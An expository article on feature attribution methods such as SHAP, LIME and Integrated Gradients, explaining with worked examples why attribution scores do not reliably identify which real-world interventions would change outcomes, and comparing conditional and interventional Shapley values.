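# Using Feature Attributions to Choose Interventions, and What the Scores Mean Causally

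## What does it mean to choose an intervention from a feature attribution?

A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and account balance and return the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. A training procedure adjusts the function until its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes of many past cases. The result is often a neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, and an applicant could not learn why the bank refused the loan by reading it line by line.

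A feature attribution divides one prediction among the features, giving each a score. An applicant might see a large negative score beside account balance and a small positive one beside age. Choosing an intervention from a feature attribution means reading the scores for one case as a ranking of what to change, so this applicant would try to change the balance first. Whether this works depends on whether the person wants a better prediction or a better outcome in the world. These are different goals, and the scores don't directly measure either.

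### What the scores measure

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a definition that fits most of the methods in use. Write $f$ for the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the case at hand, and $x'$ for a baseline, which is some reference input to compare the case with. An attribution is then a list of $d$ numbers, in which the $i$-th is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $f(x)$, relative to $x'$. The definition includes a baseline because blame needs a comparison. A person who blames the rain for a late train has in mind a dry day on which the train ran on time. For an image model the baseline could be a black image, and for tables of personal data it is often the average prediction over a population. Most methods also aim for scores that account for the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline:

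$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$.

A contribution therefore has meaning only relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At the point (1, 1), the prediction is 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), the standard methods give each feature a contribution of 1/2. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct for the same model and prediction, and they differ only because the baselines do.

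The best-known rule for dividing the credit comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how players who earn a payoff together might share it. With features in the place of players, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $d$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all $d$ features are put in random order. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the features could be revealed one at a time,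 starting with none known.

Most models have no built-in way to predict when some inputs are missing, so someone has to choose a rule for computing $v(S)$, the value function. Different rules can give different scores when features are correlated. The sum also runs over every subset of features, so each extra feature doubles the work. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, software samples feature orders at random or exploits the structure of models such as decision trees.

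Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. SHAP is a family of methods, with a software package, that uses Shapley values to explain the difference between a given prediction and the average prediction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, count it among the most widely used explanation algorithms. Part of its appeal is Lundberg and Lee's proof that, for a given value function, Shapley values are the only additive scores that sum to the prediction, are zero for a missing feature, and never fall when the model changes so that a feature adds more. None of these properties concerns what happens when somebody changes a feature.

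LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to its outputs, giving more weight to the copies nearest the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a doctor who sees that sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counts against it.

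A gradient is the slope of the prediction in each feature at the exact point where the case sits. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it as an explanation: its sign shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the prediction, and its size shows how strongly. But the slope can be zero at a point where the feature has already done its work. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the prediction is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input,

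$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and so recovers the full difference of 1.

These methods can disagree about the same prediction. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the whole prediction to the first input, while the Shapley value credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, acknowledge that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective". The differences can also be large on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is a problem for anyone who plans to act on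 the top-ranked feature, because another method may well rank a different feature first.

### From scores to a recommendation

People who receive a prediction tend to have practical questions about it. Günther and colleagues give the examples of a loan applicant who asks whether a higher income would be enough to get the loan, and a doctor who asks what the model would predict for a patient whose blood pressure went up or down. Both questions are about a change, while an attribution describes the case as it stands. The usual way to get from one to the other is a short recipe:

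1. Compute the scores for the one case.
2. Drop the features that the person cannot change, such as age.
3. Rank the rest, with the features that push the prediction furthest in the unwanted direction at the top.
4. Recommend changing the top one.

Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested something similar for drug discovery, where chemists alter a promising compound to improve its properties. They suggested that a model that comes with explanations could help chemists choose the alteration.

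Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tried a version of the recipe on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. Then they set up to ten features to their average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default had fallen after each change. They skipped the second step and ranked all the features, including the applicant's age, which no applicant can set to the average. The exercise is good evidence about how the model reacts, but no real applicant changed anything, so testing whether such advice works once people follow it would take a different kind of study.

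The second step can remove many candidates. *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) lists the ten largest SHAP scores for one Florida flood-insurance policyholder. The model predicts a loss ratio (a measure of how severe a claim would be) of 0.40 for this policyholder, against an average of 0.32. Six of the ten scores are for features that the policyholder cannot change, such as the age of the building, or cannot know in advance, such as the cause of the damage. Building age has the largest score that pushes the prediction up, so the second step removes the recipe's leading candidate.

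Four entries remain. Two are about the type of basement (−0.041 and +0.018), one is about whether the building is elevated (+0.013), and one is about where in the building the contents are (+0.008). The two basement entries describe the same basement, because the software treats each basement type as a separate yes-or-no feature, so it is hard to see what "change the top one" would mean here. Fernandes Machado and Huang found changes to these same features that would lower the prediction to somewhere between 0.34 and 0.17, even though the four scores add up to about −0.002, which seems to suggest that the policyholder has nothing to gain. The scores compare this building with an average prediction, not with the same building on a raised foundation or with a different basement. Fernandes Machado and Huang offer this single policyholder only as an illustration, but the same arithmetic applies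 generally.

### Contribution, model response and outcome effect

Choosing a flood policy from a SHAP list involves three quantities for each feature: how much the feature contributed to the prediction, how much the prediction would change if the feature changed, and how much the flood damage itself would change. The SHAP list does not include the last one. Much of the confusion about acting on attributions comes from treating these quantities as the same.

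The *contribution* is the score $\phi_i$. Its behaviour is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, with independent features. The Shapley formula then collapses to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$$

or the feature's weight times the person's distance from the average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive this step by step. In a linear model, learning the value of feature $i$ moves the prediction by the same amount whatever else one knows already, so all the orders agree and there is nothing left to average.

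The *model response* is the change in the prediction when someone alters an input by some amount $\delta$ and runs the model again:

$$R_i(\delta) = f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \delta, \dots, x_d) - f(x)$$

In the linear model, changing feature $i$ by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $w_i\delta$, which doesn't depend on the feature's average. A person who is exactly average on a feature gets a contribution of zero for it, however large its weight, but changing that feature may still move the prediction most. In nonlinear models, the contribution is even less closely related to the effect of changing the feature. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the response to swapping one input for a reference value is only one of the many marginal contributions averaged in the Shapley value, so the Shapley value does not correspond to any particular action.

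The *outcome effect* is the change in the real outcome $Y$ when somebody acts. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, set it beside the target of an ordinary attribution. SHAP and LIME explain $f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$, and a person planning an intervention needs

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x\,]$$

where $Y(a_1)$ is the outcome that would follow the action, $Y(a_0)$ is the outcome that would follow without it, and the condition restricts the average to people with characteristics $x$. The model $f$ does not occur in this expression at all. A feature can predict the outcome very well, Georgiades and Varnava note, because it is a proxy for something else, and an intervention with a real effect can receive little predictive importance.

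### Observing a value and setting it

Stating an outcome effect precisely requires notation for actions, which ordinary probability lacks. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) introduce this notation in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, using an example about ice cream sales and violent crime. The two rise and fall together because both are more common in hot weather. A causal graph has arrows from temperature to sales and to crime, but none between sales and crime, because neither causes the other. Temperature is called a confounder because it influences both of the other variables and so makes them move together.

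Now compare two ways of arriving at low sales. An analyst can pick out the days on which sales happened to be low. Those are mostly cold days, and they have less crime. Or a government can shut every ice cream shop. Sales are then low whatever the weather, which means that the arrow from temperature to sales no longer holds and has to come out of the graph. With that arrow gone nothing connects sales to crime, and crime stays as it was. The notation keeps the two apart. $P(Y = y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $y$ among cases where one finds $X$ at the value $x$, and $P(Y = y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$. In these terms, the outcome effect of moving feature $i$ by $\delta$ is

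$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_i = x_i + \delta),\, Z = z\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_i = x_i),\, Z = z\,]$$

where $z$ stands for the characteristics of the person that the action leaves alone.

Sometimes observations are enough to work out the effect of acting. If $Z$ is a measured variable that accounts for all the confounding, then

$$P(Y = y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y = y \mid X = x, Z = z)\,P(Z = z)$$

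Adjustment compares treated and untreated people within each group, then averages the results over the groups. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply this to 700 patients, some of whom took a drug. Women recovered less often than men, with or without the drug, and more women than men took it, so the pooled figures make the drug look harmful. Adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83% if everyone takes the drug and 78% if nobody does.

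Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that data alone cannot determine which variables to adjust for. A doctor cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing a symptom would cure the disease, and statistical methods alone cannot detect confounding. Every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. An ordinary predictive model summarizes this kind of joint distribution, which suggests that an attribution of its predictions cannot be a causal finding unless someone adds such an assumption.

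### The library and the tutor

A small example, with numbers chosen to keep the sums easy, has all three quantities in it. Suppose that exam scores follow the rule

$$Y = 3 \times \text{motivation} + 1 \times \text{tutoring hours}$$

Nobody records motivation. The school does record weekly library visits, and in its data these match motivation exactly, so that a student with a motivation of 5 makes 5 visits. The visits themselves do nothing for the exam. In the causal graph, motivation has one arrow to visits and another to the exam score, and is a confounder in the same way as the temperature was. Tutoring has an arrow to the score. Training a model on the school's records gives

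$$f = 3 \times \text{visits} + 1 \times \text{tutoring hours}$$

which predicts every score perfectly. Let visits and tutoring hours be independent, each with an average of 5. The average prediction is then 20.

One student makes 5 visits and has 1 hour of tutoring. The prediction is 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, which is 4 below average. If we reveal the visits first, the expected prediction stays at 20, since 5 visits is the average, and the tutoring then lowers it to 16. If we reveal the tutoring first, the expected prediction drops to 16 and the visits leave it there. The visits add 0 and the tutoring adds −4 in both orders, so those are their contributions. The linear shortcut gives the same values: 3 × (5 − 5) = 0 and 1 × (1 − 5) = −4. The choice of value function makes no difference here because the features are independent. The student can change both features, and anyone following the recipe would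 recommend more tutoring.

If the student makes two more library visits, the model's prediction rises by 6, to 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The student's motivation is still 5, so the exam score stays at 16. If the student instead gets two more hours of tutoring, the prediction and the exam score both rise to 18.

| | Contribution | Model response to two more | Outcome effect of two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library visits | 0 | +6 | 0 |
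| Tutoring hours | −4 | +2 | +2 |

So the recipe gives the right action for a student who wants a better exam score. A student who only wants a better prediction would do better with extra visits, which would raise the prediction three times as much.

The method picked the right action for this student by luck. Tutoring ranked first because the student has had so little of it, and the calculation used no information about which feature causes the score. A classmate has 1 library visit and 5 hours of tutoring, and the classmate's predicted and actual exam scores are both 8. The contributions are −12 for visits and 0 for tutoring, so the same method now selects library visits. Two more visits would again raise the prediction by 6 and the exam score by 0, while two more hours of tutoring would raise both by 2. Each action has the same effects for both students, but the ranking is reversed.

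Collecting more records of the same kind would not help the school find out whether library visits raise exam scores. Imagine another school where visits do raise scores and motivation has no effect, so that $Y = 3 \times \text{visits} + 1 \times \text{tutoring hours}$. Its records could match the original school's exactly. Training would then give the same model and the same contributions, but at this school extra visits would raise scores. Even a perfect measure of motivation would not help, because adjusting for motivation means comparing equally motivated students who make different numbers of visits, and neither school has any. To find out, a school would have to pick some students at random, get them to make two extra visits a week, and compare their exam scores with everybody else's.

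## Which version of the Shapley value fits a question about changing an input?

The choice of value function (the rule for filling in unknown features) made no difference in the library example because visits and tutoring hours were independent. Real features usually depend on each other, as when applicants with high incomes tend to have large account balances, or heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure. When they do, one of the two common value functions can give a high score to a feature that the model doesn't use.

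### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Write $x$ for the case at hand, $X$ for a case drawn at random from the population, $S$ for the known features and $\bar S$ for the others. The conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

and the interventional value function is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,]$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains the difference between conditional and interventional values with a small table of data. If only the first feature is known, and its value is 1, the conditional value is the model's average prediction over the rows in which that feature is 1. The interventional value is the average prediction over all the rows after the first column is overwritten with 1s. The conditional average uses what the known feature reveals about the others. Overwriting the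 column discards that information but keeps the unknown features' correlations with one another. If the features are independent, the rows with a 1 have the same mix of values for the other features as the whole table, so the two averages agree.

Now take a model with two inputs that uses only one of them, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Suppose the two inputs always have the same value, like one measurement recorded in two columns, and this value is −1 half the time and 1 half the time. The average prediction is then 0. In the case we want to explain, both inputs are 1, so the prediction is 1.

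| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The values differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. If $x_2$ is 1, $x_1$ must also be 1, so the conditional value rises to 1. Overwriting the $x_2$ column with 1s leaves the $x_1$ column unchanged, so the interventional value stays at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ conditional scores of 0.5 each, and interventional scores of 1 and 0.

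Changing $x_2$ alone, to any value, leaves the model's output at 1. The interventional scores are consistent with this, but the conditional scores make the two features look equally worth changing.

An unused feature can get credit even when its correlation with a used feature is imperfect. For two features with mean 0 and variance 1, Rozenfeld shows that the unused feature's conditional score for this model and case is $\rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, it gets 0.3 of the total of 1. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in the records of 25,535 people from an American health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some of the credit, while the interventional version gave it none. Chen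 and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help to expose a company that removes a protected characteristic from its model but still relies on it through correlated features.

The conditional version here violates the Dummy axiom, which Chen and colleagues credit to Sundararajan and Najmi. Under this axiom, a feature must score zero if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reconcile this violation with Lundberg and Lee's proof that Shapley values give zero to a missing feature. They point out that the Shapley properties concern the value function $v$, not the model $f$. The conditional value goes from 0 to 1 when $x_2$ joins the empty group, so $x_2$ contributes according to the formula, even though $f$ doesn't depend on it.

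### Dropping a feature as an intervention on the input

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they assumed that features were independent and computed the interventional average as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional average was itself the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average were making it worse.

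Their argument relies on the difference between observing a value and setting it, as in the ice cream example. If several inputs share a common cause, a conditional average mixes the influence of $X_1$ on the output with that of the other inputs. To isolate the influence of $X_1$, we have to set it and leave the others alone.

To say precisely what gets set, Janzing and colleagues separate the features of the real person from the numbers that go into the model. An applicant has an actual bank balance, and the bank's form has a box for the balance. Normally the two match, but a clerk could type any number into the box, and this would change neither the applicant's money nor the number in the income box. In the causal graph, arrows run from the real features to the boxes and from the boxes to the output, and no arrows run between boxes. Setting the boxes in $S$ removes the arrows into them,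 and the other boxes keep their usual joint distribution. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Computing it doesn't require knowing how income affects savings in the real world. Its only causal assumption is that a program's inputs determine its output, which is hard to dispute.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional version unsound, arguing that it treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once. With two features, the conditional scores are the average of two sets of scores, one computed as if $x_1$ caused $x_2$ and the other as if $x_2$ caused $x_1$. In the example above, the first assumption gives all the credit to $x_1$ and the second gives it all to $x_2$, so each feature's average is 0.5.

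The word "interventional" is easy to misread. The $Y$ in the equation above is the number that the program returns, and Janzing and colleagues say in a footnote that it is not a property of the outside world. The intervention is typing a different number into the program. At the school with the library, the classmate with 1 visit has an interventional contribution of −12 for visits, but going to the library more often would have no effect on the exam score. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which does include causal links between real-world features, uses "causal" in its name because "interventional" already had this narrower meaning. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, use "interventional" more broadly, for any version built on $do(X_S = x_S)$, and call the version described here "marginal", so you can't always tell from the name alone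 what someone has computed.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that the conditional version is sometimes the better guide to action. They consider one model in two settings. In a court, the model predicts reoffending from earlier offences and ignores race, although race and earlier offences are correlated in the data. A defendant should see a score of zero for race, which the interventional version provides. In a hospital, the same model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and ignores obesity. Michiels and colleagues think obesity should get some credit here, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and so the predicted risk.

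The hospital example works because the reader already knows that weight affects heart rate. If a fast heart rate caused obesity instead, or a third condition caused both, the data could look the same. Obesity would then get the same conditional score, but losing weight would not lower the predicted risk. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal relations would be a better basis than correlations, but they use correlations because the causal relations are often unknown. That is reasonable for an exploratory tool, but a patient deciding whether to lose weight needs to know whether weight affects heart rate.

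### The one intervention that the scores rank correctly

The earlier formula for a linear model, weight times distance from the mean, holds for interventional scores even when the features are correlated. Michiels and colleagues write it in a way that shows what it says about interventions:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } \mathbb{E}[x_i])$$

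The score equals the amount the prediction would fall if someone set that feature to its mean and left the others alone. Ranking features by score therefore ranks them by how much this intervention would lower the prediction. In a linear model the effects also add up, so the best three features to set to their means to lower the prediction are the three with the largest positive scores.

No other intervention has this guarantee. Suppose a lender's risk score goes up by 2 for each overdue bill and by 0.5 for each credit card. An applicant has 2 overdue bills, where the average is 1, and 7 cards, where the average is 2.

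| | Overdue bills | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the risk score | +2 | +2.5 |
| Fall in the score if set to the average | 2 | 2.5 |
| Fall in the score if reduced by one | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the score if reduced to zero | 4 | 3.5 |

Credit cards have the larger contribution, and closing five of them lowers the score more than paying one bill. But if the applicant can only pay one bill or close one card, paying the bill lowers the score four times as much. Paying every bill also lowers it more than closing every card. The applicant would have no reason to aim for the average and stop at one overdue bill.

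Even the guarantee about the mean does not hold for nonlinear models. In the earlier model that multiplies two features, each feature had a score of 1/2 at the point (1, 1). The scores are the same if the features are independent and both have a mean of 0, but setting either feature to its mean lowers the prediction by 1, twice its score.

### Three tests of the two versions

Chen and colleagues published the best-known comparison of the two versions in 2020. They proposed that the choice depends on whether the scores should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they ran one experiment for each.

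In the experiment on the model, the LendingClub test, the researchers set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, once using interventional scores and once using conditional scores. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default far more. It was almost certain to do better, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and the linear formula is exact for setting features to their means. The experiment does show that the choice of version matters on real data, since the features were correlated enough for the conditional ranking to do much worse.

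For the experiment on the data, Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity, plus noise, so those genes were the true causes. They then fitted a lasso, a kind of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores under each version. The test was how many of the 40 each version placed near the top of its list. Both versions did better than a random order, and this time the conditional version found more of the 40 at each position in the list.

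This result arises because the lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a group whose activity goes up and down together, and it may well drop a gene that matters. The interventional version gives a dropped gene zero, but the conditional version gives it a share of the credit of the genes it is correlated with. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give a more general reason. As a model gets closer to the true probabilities, the conditional value of a group of features approaches the probability of the outcome given those features. The scores then describe how well each feature predicts the outcome, whatever the model's internal weights.

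A biologist choosing genes for a laboratory experiment may accept this, since a few non-causal genes on the list would waste only a few experiments. The simulation also made the method's task easier, because all 40 causes were among the measured genes and no hidden factor influenced both the genes and the drug response. In the school library example, motivation drives the scores but isn't recorded, so the conditional version would credit the visits just as the interventional version does.

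Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to get a similar result. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features, and used interventional scores. These scores identified more of the causal genes with the elastic net than with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

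In 2023, Michiels and colleagues applied the design of the LendingClub test to data on house prices around Boston. They imagined a mayor who wants to raise the median house price and sets the features with the most negative scores to their means. With a linear model, choosing features by interventional scores again raised the predicted price fastest on average across 200 randomly chosen towns, and choosing them by conditional scores raised it slowest.

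Then they changed the intervention. A mayor can't just set the crime rate to the regional average, they reasoned, because how far it can fall depends on other things about the town, such as its schools. So they set each feature to its mean given the features that had not yet changed. This time a third score, one of their own, did best. It is the part of the conditional score that comes from a feature's own role in the model, without the credit it receives through correlated features. In the example with identical features, the conditional scores are 0.5 and 0.5, and this part is 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. For a linear model, it equals the average effect of setting the feature to these conditional means, so this result was as predictable as the earlier one for the interventional version. With a random forest, a nonlinear model made of many decision trees, the differences were in the same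 direction but smaller.

In both tests, the best score was the one whose formula matched the change the researchers had decided to make. The mayor can't learn from either test which change to make. Neither test involved an actual change in any town's crime rate or house prices.

### The objection from impossible inputs

Overwriting a column in a table of real people can produce people who could not exist. Rozenfeld's example is a model that takes a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. If we fill in a random age for somebody with a licence, some of the drivers will be ten years old. The example with identical features has the same problem, because calculating the interventional value of $x_2$ involves running the model on a case with $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$, although the two features are always equal in the data.

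Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such cases and has to extrapolate, so the scores partly reflect arbitrary behaviour. In extreme cases, the model may have no output at all. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which an applicant cannot both have credit and have failed a check. The model has no value for that combination, and the ordinary SHAP scores of both people in the example are undefined.

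Frye and colleagues make the most detailed case for conditional scores. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, then the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ make the same prediction for every real case. But when both features are 1, their interventional scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2), while the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5) for all three. Frye and colleagues think that models which behave identically on real data should get identical explanations, and that giving them different ones invites abuse. To show how, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then adjusted it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, yet the interventional score for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

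They also built a test with known right answers. Each of 10,000 artificial cases had 20 features, which in normal cases were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the other 15. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, and an explanation counted as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the features had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors. The interventional calculation mixes values from different cases, and mixing two normal cases produces one that looks like an outlier. This makes outlier detection an unusually hard task for it, so the error rates are probably a poor guide to how it would perform on a typical credit model.

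Rozenfeld defends the interventional version by arguing that its problem is practical. Sparse data and models that extrapolate badly cause the problem, and better engineering can at least partly fix it. In this view, the conditional version is flawed in principle.

Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Janzing on the original argument, accept more of the objection. They keep the intervention but average only over inputs that fall in a realistic region $Z$:

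$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\,]$$

In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs is used to exclude the others. This makes it much harder to manipulate the scores by changing how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. But the restriction can bring back the original problem of giving credit to an unused feature. If the features are always equal and $Z$ contains only cases in which they match, then setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves only cases with $x_1 = 1$, and the scores go back to 0.5 each.

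A simpler remedy is to compare each person with similar people. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) explained a prediction of death within 15 years for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, age and sex dominated the scores. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. They suggest that this approach could also reduce the number of unrealistic inputs. It also helps in choosing an intervention, because grouping people by characteristics they can't change shifts credit towards those they can.

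How much the objection matters depends on what the scores are for. Someone checking a model for bias on real applicants has good reason to disregard its behaviour on applicants who can't exist, but someone asking what happens if one input changes and the others don't may be asking about such a case. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ respond differently when $x_2$ changes alone, but their conditional scores are the same and so can't show the difference. Interventional scores can, at least for linear models. If the changed input is unrealistic, though, the model's response to it may be meaningless even if the scores describe it correctly.

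### Where the debate stands in 2025 and 2026

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most widely used packages compute the interventional version. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the variant for decision trees, use it by default. Most people who run SHAP without changing the settings are therefore probably getting interventional scores.

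Researchers have not agreed on which version to use. Gnasso works on the conditional version but calls the choice "not a settled matter" because the two versions estimate different quantities. In Gnasso's account, the interventional version is for questions about intervening on the model's inputs, and the conditional version is for questions about which features carry information in the population. Sarpong and Commey largely agree, and ask authors to state which version they have computed. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) picks the conditional version for systems that choose actions step by step, because mixing features can produce an invalid state, such as an impossible position in a game. It also plays down the Dummy axiom because most trained models use every available feature at least a little. This is a fair point, but a feature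 with a tiny weight can still get a large conditional score if it is correlated with another feature.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. They judged whether each case was risky, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without. No version reliably made them more accurate. With conditional scores, the odds of reporting greater confidence were 1.58 times as high as with no explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times as high. The reviewers weren't choosing what to change, so the study doesn't test how well any version guides interventions. It does suggest that people won't notice from an explanation alone that it uses the wrong version.

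## Do the scores show which way to move a feature?

A positive score for a feature does not necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction further. The LendingClub test did not have to choose a direction, because every change was a move to the average. Take a model with one feature, $f(x) = x(3 - x)$, a baseline of 0 and a case at $x = 2$. The model predicts 2 for the case and 0 for the baseline. Any method whose scores add up to the difference between the two predictions must give $x$ a score of +2, since it is the only feature. But raising $x$ to 2.5 lowers the prediction to 1.25, and raising it to 3 lowers it to 0. The prediction reaches its maximum of 2.25 when $x$ is lowered to 1.5.

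The contribution compares the prediction at 2 with the prediction at 0. But the right direction to move the feature depends on how the prediction at 2 compares with the predictions at 1.9 and 2.1, and the curve turns somewhere between 0 and 2.

Even in a linear model, which has no turns, the sign of a score doesn't show which way to move a feature, because it also depends on whether the person is above or below average. At the school with the library, where the average was 5 hours of tutoring, a student with 1 hour has a contribution of −4 and a student with 9 hours has +4, yet one more hour raises both predictions by 1. Anyone who knows the average can correct for this by dividing the score by the distance from the average, which recovers the weight of 1 for both students. This correction fails for the curve, because at $x = 2$ it gives +2 divided by 2, or +1, while the actual slope is −1.

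A feature's score can also change sign when only the reference population changes. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example with the model $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person whose second feature is 4. Raising that feature slightly lowers the prediction at a rate of 8 per unit, whatever the reference population. But the feature's Shapley value is −3 if its values in that population are uniformly distributed from 2 to 5, and +12 if they are uniformly distributed from 2 to 8.

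### Two models with the same score

How far does the problem extend beyond a few awkward functions? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about methods with two properties. The first is completeness, the name for scores adding up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. The second is linearity. If a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, then each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such a model, the two properties together leave only one possible score for feature $j$:

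$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version, but it would need a different proof.

They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that raising a feature raises the prediction near the given input, and the alternative is that it lowers the prediction. The user has some rule for turning the scores alone into an answer. The rule's specificity is the probability that it returns "raises" when the prediction rises, and its sensitivity is the probability that it returns "lowers" when the prediction falls. Both are worst-case figures over all the models the user considers possible.

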